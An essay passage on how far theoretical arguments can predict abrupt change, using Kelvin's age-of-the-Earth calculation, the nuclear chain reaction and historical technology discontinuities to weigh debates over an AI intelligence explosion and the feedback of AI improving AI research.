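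Sempere adds that believers often face objections one at a time. He has heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer rejects their view for a different reason, and that they can win newcomers over by talking to each one individually. A newcomer with a single objection may lose the argument to someone who has answered it many times before, even though all the objections together might have been convincing.

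A persuasive case for a claim is weaker evidence if people could easily have made one for a false claim. As a rough illustration, suppose we give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and a dedicated community would have a 90% chance of producing a persuasive case for it if it were true. If the community would have only a 10% chance of producing one if the claim were false, a persuasive case should raise our estimate to 50%. If its members are clever and motivated enough to have a 60% chance, a persuasive case should raise our estimate only to about 14%.

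Selection is a reason to infer little from winning debates, but it is not evidence that the winners are wrong. The forecaster who made the comparison with apologists also recalled that defenders of evolution, who were right, had prepared equally thorough answers to creationists.

More people have worked on the sceptical case since Sempere wrote in January 2023. Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied at length while praising him as substantive and clearly in good faith. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the same book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that a thorough refutation is harder to write because the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to. They also begin by saying that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the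 world. That gives them a motive to find arguments that it won't, so the newer sceptical writing needs some discount too.

### Adding independent arguments

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the chance that every argument for it is flawed, though not to zero. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A safety analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had three parts, each covering the case in which the earlier parts fail. First, several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if those theories are wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that the Earth would have stopped, yet the Earth has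 survived. Third, if that is wrong, any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If two independent arguments about AI each have a 0.35 chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 0.58 (1 − 0.65²). Two people who would give the conclusion probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05 if neither argument were sound then give it about 0.70 and 0.60. Their estimates are about 11 percentage points apart, compared with 16 after one argument and about 7 after three.

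Arguments about AI tend to share premises, which limits how much having several of them raises the chance that at least one is sound. If every argument relies on a concept of intelligence that has a 50% chance of fitting real systems, the chance that at least one is sound can't exceed 50%. A measured trend that doesn't depend on that concept would help more than another deduction that uses it.

Ord and colleagues also suggest testing the theory behind a risk estimate on the smaller, more common accidents it predicts, and having other people repeat the calculations. To counter bias, they would split an assessment between a blue team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a red team of devil's advocates that tries to show a danger. The teams would criticise each other's work over several rounds. For a prediction that AI will be dangerous, the red team would have to argue the opposite,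 and someone would have to pay its members to continue even after they had dismissed the whole subject.

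## Kelvin's calculation of the age of the Earth

The usual story of why Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed is wrong, though a similar story is true of his estimate for the Sun. According to the usual story, Kelvin calculated that the Earth was at most a few hundred million years old, and physicists then discovered radioactivity, a source of heat he could not have known about. The estimate has therefore become a standard example of a scientific argument that failed because of something nobody had thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg rely on this story when they cite Kelvin as a case of inadequate theory.

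### A cooling ball of rock

The physicist William Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), published the calculation 30 years before he became Lord Kelvin. Rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth. Kelvin supposed that the planet had solidified from molten rock, and asked how long it would have needed to cool to its present state. His answer depended on four premises:

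1. Energy is conserved.
2. The Earth is rigid, so heat moves through it only by conduction, passing from hot rock to cooler rock next to it.
3. The rock has the same properties throughout.
4. There is no undiscovered source of heat.

Heat takes four times as long to travel twice as far by conduction. In *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007), the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter compare the young Earth to a turkey moved straight from the oven to a freezer. After five minutes only the outer centimetre has cooled, and after 20 minutes only the outer two. The temperature near the surface therefore rises less steeply with depth as time passes, and this gradient can be used to calculate how long the turkey has been in the freezer.

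For a large body of rock that starts at one temperature throughout, the theory of heat developed by the French mathematician Joseph Fourier gives the gradient at the surface:

G = T / √(πκt)

Solving for the age gives:

t = T² / (πκG²)

Here t is the time since cooling began, T is how much hotter the rock was than the surface at the start, and G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth. The remaining symbol, κ, is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how readily heat spreads through the rock. Kelvin took T as 3,900 °C, G as 36 °C per kilometre (0.036 °C per metre) and κ as about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second:

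t = 3,900² / (π × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.036²) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds

That is about 100 million years, and *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* gives 98 million. Kelvin knew that his inputs were rough. The gradients he quoted ranged from about 17 to 120 °C per kilometre, and nobody knew much about how very hot rock conducts heat. He therefore gave a wide range, from 20 million to 400 million years.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, 11 times Kelvin's upper limit. His formula gives that age only with an initial temperature of about 26,000 °C or a gradient of about 5 °C per kilometre, and no plausible measurement is close to either. England and colleagues report that with the best modern values, the formula gives only 24 to 96 million years. Kelvin's estimate was too low because the model itself was wrong, even though he had been careful about the numbers in it.

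### Perry's correction

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the mistake in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately and, when that failed, published his criticism in *Nature* in 1895. Perry questioned the premise that the Earth's interior is rigid, not the arithmetic.

In Kelvin's model, the gradient keeps falling because the cooled outer layer keeps getting thicker. Perry saw that this layer would stay thin if something carried heat up to it from below, as convection does in a fluid when hot material rises and cool material sinks. If a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covers a perfectly convecting interior, the measured gradients are consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

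A simplified version of the model shows where the extra time comes from. The gradient in the lid is the temperature beneath it divided by its thickness, L. With Kelvin's 3,900 °C and a lid of 50 kilometres, it starts at 78 °C per kilometre. The interior stays well mixed, so it cools as a whole, and the gradient falls exponentially:

G = (T / L) × e^(−t/τ), where τ = RL / (3κ)

R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. With Kelvin's own inputs, including his value for κ, the time τ is 2.8 billion years, and the gradient takes about 2.2 billion years to fall from 78 °C per kilometre to the 36 °C per kilometre that he used. In Kelvin's model, only heat from the outer 100 kilometres or so could reach the surface, whereas in Perry's, heat from the whole planet can.

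Kelvin knew about convection, and described it in his 1862 paper as something that happened while the Earth was still liquid. In *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* (1865), he also named a fluid interior among the ideas that might allow the Earth an unlimited past, and dismissed it. The Earth's response to the tides gave him evidence against a fluid interior, because it shows that the Earth is more rigid than glass and probably more rigid than steel.

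But tides pull on the Earth for hours, and Kelvin needed it to stay rigid for many millions of years. He stated that the Earth is rigid, but didn't state his assumption that something rigid over a few hours is also rigid over geological time. This was a hidden assumption in the sense used for Omohundro's robot. Perry pointed out that passages in mines gradually close up. "I know that solid rock is not like cobbler's wax," he wrote, but the time was long and the forces were great.

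The wax was a reference to one of Kelvin's favourite demonstrations, in which he floated corks on water, covered them with shoemaker's wax and put bullets on top. The wax seemed solid, but after a year the corks had risen through it and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. Kelvin used this to explain how the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, could be both stiff and yielding. He already had a counterexample to his own assumption but had not connected it with the Earth.

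### Better measurements, worse answers

Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock, and in *On the Age of the Earth* (1895) he worked out how a sphere would cool if its conductivity varied with temperature. Kelvin disputed this suggestion in a reply that appeared as Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), citing experiments on five kinds of rock. Conductivity hardly changed with temperature in basalt and marble, and it fell in rock salt, anhydrite and quartz. These experiments were a fair answer to the suggestion about conductivity, but they had no bearing on convection.

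The same reply used new experimental data showing that a typical basalt is thoroughly liquid at 1,300 °C, a third of the temperature Kelvin had assumed in 1862. Since the age depends on the square of that temperature, this change alone cut his estimate to roughly 10 million years. After allowing for the effect of pressure, which raises the melting point at depth, Kelvin largely accepted the geologist Clarence King's figure of 24 million years.

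Kelvin had therefore replaced a guess with a measurement and ended up four times further from the truth. His guess had been much too high, which had partly made up for the convection missing from his model. Reducing parameter uncertainty helps only if the model is roughly right. Otherwise, better inputs can narrow the range of estimates while moving it further from the true value.

### Why radioactive heat hardly matters

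In 1903, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat. Ernest Rutherford lectured on the subject the next year and noticed Kelvin in the audience. As Rutherford told it, he avoided an awkward moment by saying that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age "provided no new source of heat was discovered", and Kelvin beamed at him. England and colleagues suspect that this anecdote helped sustain the popular explanation that Kelvin's estimate was wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity. Historians have repeated this explanation too. Burchfield (1975) writes in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* that radioactivity "destroyed the basis for Kelvin's calculations".

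The discovery of radioactivity showed that Kelvin's fourth premise was false, but correcting it barely changes his answer. Radioactive decay inside the Earth produces about 2 × 10¹³ watts, around half of the heat that now escapes. Most of it comes from deep in the mantle, the 2,900 kilometres of rock above the core. But in Kelvin's model, conduction can bring heat to the surface within 100 million years from only the outer 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle's volume.

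If the radioactive material is spread evenly, only about 5% of its heat, or 10¹² watts, affects the surface. This is 2.5% of the total heat flow. Taking 2.5% off the gradient raises the age by about 5%, from 98 million years to 103 million. England and colleagues report that a careful calculation using the real distribution also leaves Kelvin's answer almost unchanged.

Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also argues that Kelvin's main error was to assume that heat could leave the Earth only by conduction, and that an Earth without any radioactivity would very likely convect anyway. Radioactivity did give scientists a way to date rocks, and those dates proved Kelvin wrong but did not explain his error.

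Kelvin's formula still works where its premises hold. New ocean floor forms hot at volcanic ridges and cools from above as it moves away, much as Kelvin imagined the whole planet cooling. The formula explains the depth of most of the sea floor, but it fails near the ridges, where circulating water carries heat, and for floor older than 80 or 90 million years. In Ord and colleagues' terms, Kelvin's theory and calculations were adequate for the Earth, but his model was not.

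### The Sun

Kelvin's estimate for the Sun failed in a different way. Gravity seemed to be the only plausible source of so much energy, as it would have heated the Sun's material as it fell together. In an 1862 essay, whose conclusions he reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses* (1889), Kelvin compared this store of heat with the Sun's yearly output. He estimated that the store was at least 10 million times the yearly output, and possibly 50 or 100 million times. He concluded that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

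The Sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium. Perry could correct the estimate for the Earth with physics that Kelvin already knew, but nobody in 1862 could have done the same for the Sun, because fusion was unknown. A critic might have challenged the assumptions about the Sun's density, for example, and still have calculated an age that was far too short.

Kelvin thus made two different kinds of error about the same question. In his calculation for the Earth, he overlooked an assumption that other people could find by examining his argument. His calculation for the Sun was wrong because he lacked a piece of physics, which nobody could have discovered just by examining the argument.

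### A gap with a name but no content

Even so, fusion may not have been an unknown unknown for Kelvin, because he explicitly allowed for unknown sources of heat. He wrote that people could not count on the Sun's heat for many million years longer unless there were "sources now unknown to us". He was writing about the Sun's future, but the same reservation applies to its past. He also considered whether chemical reactions deep underground might be heating the Earth. He thought this extremely improbable, though not impossible, and preferred to assume that the Earth was a warm body cooling down.

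Fusion is better described as an unknown unknown, even though Kelvin allowed for an unknown source of heat. He could not say how much heat such a source might provide or how anyone would look for it, so his reservation was no more use in a calculation than the statistician's catch-all hypothesis. If mentioning an unknown source were enough to make it a known unknown, forecasters could get rid of all their unknown unknowns by adding the words "or something else", and the distinction would be useless.

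The label was still useful because critics could see from it which part of the argument to challenge. In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth as an Abode* (1899), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin asked whether anyone understood matter well enough to rule out unrecognised sources of heat inside the Sun. He suggested that atoms might be "the seats of enormous energies" and that the extreme conditions at the Sun's centre might release some of them. This was a known unknown, since Chamberlin had no mechanism or figure but had said where the energy might be and that there might be a great deal of it. His suggestion gave physicists something to investigate.

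A caveat has little value if the person who states it then reports the same probability as before, and Kelvin's own reservation did not make him less confident. By 1899 he was saying that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 40 million years ago, probably much nearer 20. Chamberlin objected to the many expressions of certainty in Kelvin's address and warned against "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises".

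### Two estimates that agreed

Kelvin was confident partly because his results agreed with each other. In his 1895 reply he quoted King, who had compared an age of 24 million years for the Earth with 15 or 20 million for the Sun. King wrote that this agreement "certainly strengthens the physical case" and put the burden of proof on the geologists.

Agreement between separate estimates is usually evidence that they are right, but that evidence can be weaker than it looks. Suppose both estimates were worthless and could have landed anywhere between 10 million and 10 billion years, with each factor of ten equally likely. They would have come within a factor of two of each other about 19% of the time. Two sound estimates would almost always agree that closely, so the match favours "both sound" over "both worthless" by about five to one. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally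 likely should have become about 84% sure that the estimates were sound.

The estimates were also less independent than they seemed, since both assumed there was no undiscovered source of energy. But their agreement was largely a coincidence rather than a result of this shared assumption. The Earth estimate was too low because it left out convection, and the Sun estimate was too low because it left out fusion.

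A second estimate for the Earth would have been a better check. Stevenson points out that Kelvin could have divided the planet's total heat by its rate of heat loss, which gives around 10 billion years with current figures, 100 times the result of the conduction model. Such a large gap would have shown that the answer depended on how heat escapes the Earth.

### Geology against physics

Kelvin's result also conflicted with evidence from outside physics. As the historian Frank James recounts, Charles Darwin had calculated in 1859 that the Weald, a region of southern England, was 300 million years old and that the Earth was much older. (The rocks there are in fact less than 150 million years old.) When Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history could have lasted 10 billion years, Ramsay said yes. He added that he could not judge the physicists' reasons any better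 than Kelvin could judge the geologists'.

The geologists were right that Kelvin's limit was too short, but they could not say which of his premises was false, and many of their own figures were at least as inaccurate as his. Their disagreement with Kelvin was a reason to recheck the physics. According to the Tuapeka Times' *Geological Time* (1895), Perry did so because geologists and biologists agreed that the short ages could not be right.

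Both sides of the dispute about theoretical prediction can learn from Kelvin. He had measured his inputs, relied on a well-confirmed law and tested the Earth's rigidity against the tides. Kelvin had checked his argument far more thoroughly than Good had checked his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, but Kelvin's central estimate was still about 46 times too low. His test of rigidity covered the wrong length of time. Critics who ask theorists to test each step should also ask whether the tests resemble the conditions in which the step has to hold.

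Defenders can point out that Perry, a theorist, found the flaw nine years before Curie and Laborde's discovery and without any new observation. But he showed only that the Earth could be billions of years old, and radioactive dating later established that it was. He also persuaded very few people. Biologists welcomed his conclusion but admitted they could not follow his argument, and geologists took it as proof that their intuition was better than physics. England and colleagues think that scientists could have accepted continental drift decades before the 1960s if they had understood Perry, because a flowing mantle allows continents to move.

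Kelvin was also right that the Earth has a finite age. Many geologists had assumed that its past was unlimited, but he showed that a planet cannot have been losing heat from a finite store forever. Historians still disagree about his influence. Burchfield describes one who thinks Kelvin damaged geology for a generation and another who thinks he was basically correct to attack the idea of endless time, and places himself closer to the second. Kelvin's argument for a finite age needed little more than the conservation of energy, and its conclusion has survived, but his figure of 24 million years also needed a correct account of the Earth's interior, which he did not have.

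## When theory can foresee an abrupt change

Perry was explaining the past when he corrected Kelvin, and it is harder to predict an abrupt change that has never happened before. Theory has had one famous success of this kind, when physicists understood the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone produced one. They also spent those years measuring, and the theory would have been much less useful without the measurements.

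### How often technology jumps

People call almost any fast change abrupt, so a measure helps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technologies last substantially updated in 2020, measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

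The researchers looked at 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of a century or more. Old records are patchy, so a jump in a ragged trend may mean nothing. Only 12 trends (32%) had a jump of a century or more that also broke clearly with the earlier pattern, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so the 32% figure is at best an upper bound for technology in general.

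Neither of the survey's two AI trends contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Computer chess had one jump of a bit over five years in 2007, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. A development can evidently be very important without producing a large jump in the obvious metric.

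The size of a jump also depends on which curve one extrapolates. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic curve fits the earlier warships better, but it reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years after the *Great Eastern*.

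Some jumps were predictable, such as the one ballistic missiles made in the record for transatlantic speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can go far only by going fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle covers a distance d at an average ground speed of √(gd/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Crossing the Atlantic means covering about 2,600 kilometres, so the missile must average about 7,000 knots. The fastest transatlantic aircraft of 1945 flew at 288 knots. As Grace points out, someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast that the record would leap as soon as rockets had the range, though not by plotting the record alone.

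Physicists have also used theory to rule out a jump that later happened. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Physicists took the 1957 theory of superconductivity, which won a Nobel Prize, to exclude superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend in record temperatures. The missile forecast relied on laws of motion that hold for any projectile, whereas the 30-kelvin limit extended a theory of known superconductors to a kind of material that hardly anyone had tried.

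### The chain reaction

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and the nucleus releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can strike other nuclei, and the process can grow. Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way, and the first ones he suspected, such as beryllium, did not. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and experiments in the following months showed that a splitting nucleus releases two or three neutrons.

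Many of those neutrons escape or get absorbed without splitting anything. The quantity that matters is therefore the multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. After n generations, one neutron has become kⁿ neutrons. Over a thousand generations:

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Over a thousand generations, a difference of 2% in k separates a 21,000-fold increase from near extinction. The formula doesn't give the time this takes, which depends on how long a generation lasts. A thousand generations take one second if each lasts a thousandth of a second, and almost three years if each lasts a day.

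Nobody could deduce whether uranium would reach k = 1. In a reactor so large that no neutrons escape, k is the product of four numbers, which describe how many neutrons the fuel releases and what happens to them on the way to the next fission. Typical values are 1.65, 0.71, 0.87 and 1.02, which give k = 1.04. If any one were 5% lower, k would be 0.99 and the reaction would die out.

So physicists measured the factor by experiment. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016), Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others began experiments at Columbia University in 1939 with "piles" of uranium and other materials. EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction* recounts that they had built thirty trial piles by the time they started on the full-size reactor in Chicago in 1942. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* reports that the trials gave a factor of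 1.07 for the arrangement of uranium metal at the centre of the reactor and 1.04 for one of the arrangements around it. Those figures leave out the neutrons that escape through the surface. To sustain a chain reaction, a reactor with a factor of 1.07 has to be big enough to keep at least 93.5% of its neutrons.

They could also watch the real pile approach the threshold. If a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile with k below 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source alone would supply. That is 2 times at k = 0.5, 10 times at 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. The neutron count rises so sharply near the threshold that it is hard to extrapolate. But theory showed that the reciprocal of the count is proportional to 1 − k, which falls steadily to zero as k approaches 1, so physicists knew to plot the reciprocal and could extrapolate it to the threshold.

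Fermi expected the pile to pass the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction between its 56th and 57th layers, and on 2 December 1942 it did. At 56 layers the pile would have done nothing, but adding the 57th without supervision could have killed everyone nearby. Fermi ran it at half a watt for a few minutes, controlling it with neutron-absorbing cadmium rods. He could locate the threshold from theory and measure which side of it a given pile was on. Steinhardt, who uses the same example, observes that AI developers have no equivalent of the cadmium rods and no measure of how close they are to a threshold.

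### Rutherford, Szilard and the choice of examples

Ord and Yudkowsky instead conclude from this history that confident dismissals by experts deserve little trust. In the usual telling, the leading nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. In 1939, Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", but he later achieved one.

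Michael Aird argues in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that these cases show less than they seem to. Rutherford's pessimism irritated Szilard and set him looking for a way to prove it wrong, so the timing was not a coincidence. The exact date of Szilard's idea is also in dispute, and Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten percent, which may have been a reasonable estimate even though the chain reaction worked.

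Aird also objects to the way people choose such examples. Someone looking for experts who were badly wrong about technology could find four cases whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so the four cases are almost no evidence of how often experts are right. Commenters replied that when an expert's dismissal of a discovery prompts someone to make it, technology looks even less predictable. They also said that the word "remote" misleads listeners whatever probability the speaker had in mind. These are fair points about Rutherford and Fermi, but they don't address the objection about selection.

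The same objection applies to Szilard as an example of successful theory. People remember him because the threshold he predicted was real. Theorists have presumably imagined many thresholds that did not exist, but people have no reason to tell stories about those.

### When growth feeds on itself

Good's loop resembles a chain reaction, with improvements to AI in place of neutrons. Ord's growth law for capability, A, can be written as:

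dA/dt = cA^p

If A starts at 1, the solution is A = e^(ct) when p is 1, and otherwise:

A = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1 − p))

When p is above 1, the bracket reaches zero at t = 1/[c(p − 1)], and the curve has a vertical asymptote at that time. When p is below 1, growth continues, but its percentage rate falls. In the table, c is 1 per year.

| Exponent p | Capability after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
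|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |

After a year the three curves are only about 5% apart, which is closer than anyone can measure the capability of AI. After ten years they describe completely different worlds. An error of 0.1 in the exponent is enough to turn a runaway into a slowdown, just as an error of a few percent in k was enough for a reactor. ("Infinite" really means that the equation has stopped applying, because some limit must intervene first.)

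But Fermi could measure k in trial piles that obeyed the same physics as the full-size one. Researchers can measure today's feedback between AI and AI research, but the exponent may change as capability rises. Nobody can build a small trial version of a system far more capable than people.

### Yudkowsky's case for an explosion

Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on a particular exponent. He set out much of it in a debate with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had argued that AI would transform the world more gradually. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous impact, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller impact. So he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

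In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that their effects will be proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, yet they have far less than 10% of our impact on the environment. Evolution produced this difference by adding fairly few genes, so a small change to a design can make a huge range of new abilities possible. An AI could also inspect its own code, copy itself and run experiments on the copies, which no human has been able to do.

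Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select animals for economic usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to build useful systems and so will find and sell less capable versions along the way. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, saying that Christiano identifies a difference between the two cases and then assumes that progress will be smooth. He grants that current training methods follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, because models can learn shallow patterns across many subjects at once.

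The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a small change in design can have very large effects. But it covers a single transition that took millions of years, so it is weak evidence about how often or how fast this happens.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. They treat the outcome of building superintelligence with current methods as an easy call, and the date and the details as hard ones.

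A prediction is easy when almost every way the details could turn out leads to the same result. For ice, a well-tested theory and long experience both support that claim. For the nuclear chain reaction, it was easy to predict in 1939 that neutrons would multiply if k exceeded 1, but hard to predict whether k could exceed 1 in uranium. Fermi put the chance at 10%. Similarly, self-improving AI would clearly have runaway growth if p stayed above 1, but it is hard to predict whether p will stay that high. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their conclusion doesn't need a runaway, because AI that became superhuman slowly might be just as dangerous. That reply would depend on claims about what AI systems will want, and Omohundro's claims of that kind had problems.

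### Hanson's objection

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the intelligence explosion in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson objected to untested abstractions there too, particularly Yudkowsky's "optimisation power" and "recursion". He preferred the abstractions that economists use to explain growth and innovation, because they had at least held up when tested against some data.

Hanson still expected rapid change. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Another shift of that size would bring the doubling time down to months or weeks. But he expected many firms and machines to share in the growth, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of the rest.

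Yudkowsky replied that the economists' data all came from a period in which human brains stayed the same. Models fitted to that period describe what unchanging minds do with better tools, and they may be a poor guide to minds that improve themselves. This is a good reason to doubt the economists' abstractions, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's new ones. Hanson's extrapolation also relies on very few past shifts, so neither man had much evidence to test his ideas against. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which provides more evidence, and current estimates of how this work feeds back into AI progress come from growth models of the kind Hanson favoured.

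### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to leave people as far behind as mice are behind us. He calls the claim that it would extraordinary and says it needs correspondingly strong evidence, because rapid growth usually levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026. The population is about eight billion, and the projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

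That example shows that a hyperbola is a poor guide to where growth ends. But the population did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and if growth itself is dangerous, a levelling-off after enormous growth may come too late to prevent harm. A nuclear chain reaction also stops when its fuel flies apart, but only after it has released enough energy to cause an explosion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. His main example is Moore's law, which researchers kept going from 1971 to 2014 only by putting in about 18 times as much effort. This counts against Bostrom, who had modelled the growth of intelligence as:

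rate of change = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the amount of effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it, the exponent p is 2 and growth explodes. If recalcitrance stays constant instead, p is 1. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had produced something like Moore's law, and inferred that recalcitrance could fall in inverse proportion to intelligence.

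The correction is right, but it changes the result less than Thorstad suggests. Transistor counts doubled roughly 21 times in that period, so an 18-fold rise in effort works out to only about 15% per doubling. Putting this into Bostrom's equation lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8. If AI did the research, and each doubling of hardware raised its research output by more than about 15%, the doublings would come faster and faster. An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

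That makes another of Thorstad's objections more important. He argues that better hardware brings disappointingly small gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

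However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo system, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially rising odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a plausible metric that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supplied one in 2025 when it reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. None of these scales is the true measure of intelligence, and none directly measures how much extra research a better system gets done, which is what the loop depends on.

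He next considers bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. This is a strong objection to a thousandfold acceleration but a weak one to a tenfold acceleration, which many people would already find alarming. Physical limits also leave room for large improvements. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they cannot shrink much further, but better software does not need smaller transistors. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics clearly allows far more efficient intelligence than today's data centres provide.

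These replies do not show that an explosion will happen, and Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict one. Chalmers, for example, supported the claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter systems only by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. One observation from the early days of computing can't show that returns won't diminish over many rounds of improvement.

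### Attempts to measure the feedback

The central estimates of r, the returns to research effort, ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the effective workforce doubles whenever the software gets twice as good, and that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
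|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 72% | 3.4 years |

The central estimates all fall on the explosive side of the threshold, but the times they imply for a thousandfold improvement differ by a factor of almost two. A modest error in the lowest estimate would put it on the other side of the threshold.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research institute Forethought, modelled the same loop in 2025 with a wide range of values. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. By the measure AI Impacts used, exactly ten years of progress in one year is a nine-year discontinuity, which is below the threshold for its survey. Either that threshold is very high or some of what people call an explosion is fairly mild by historical standards.

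Computing power is the main uncertainty. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it. In one version of their model they can, so adding many AI researchers would speed up progress even with a fixed supply of chips. Another version accounts for the growing amount of computing power that frontier experiments need. In that version, extra researchers can't make up for the shortage, and the loop of AI improving AI would stall. Both versions use the same data, so the forecast depends on which model is right, as Kelvin's estimate did.

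### Steinhardt's third reference point

Steinhardt makes a more general argument for using theory, one that doesn't depend on self-improvement. Machine learning keeps producing what he calls emergent behaviour, qualitative changes that come from adding more of something. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from data at all. Cheap computing power later let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods. GPT-3 could then pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it to. In a phenomenon called grokking, small networks memorised their training examples after about 1,000 steps but began to get new examples right only after about 100,000.

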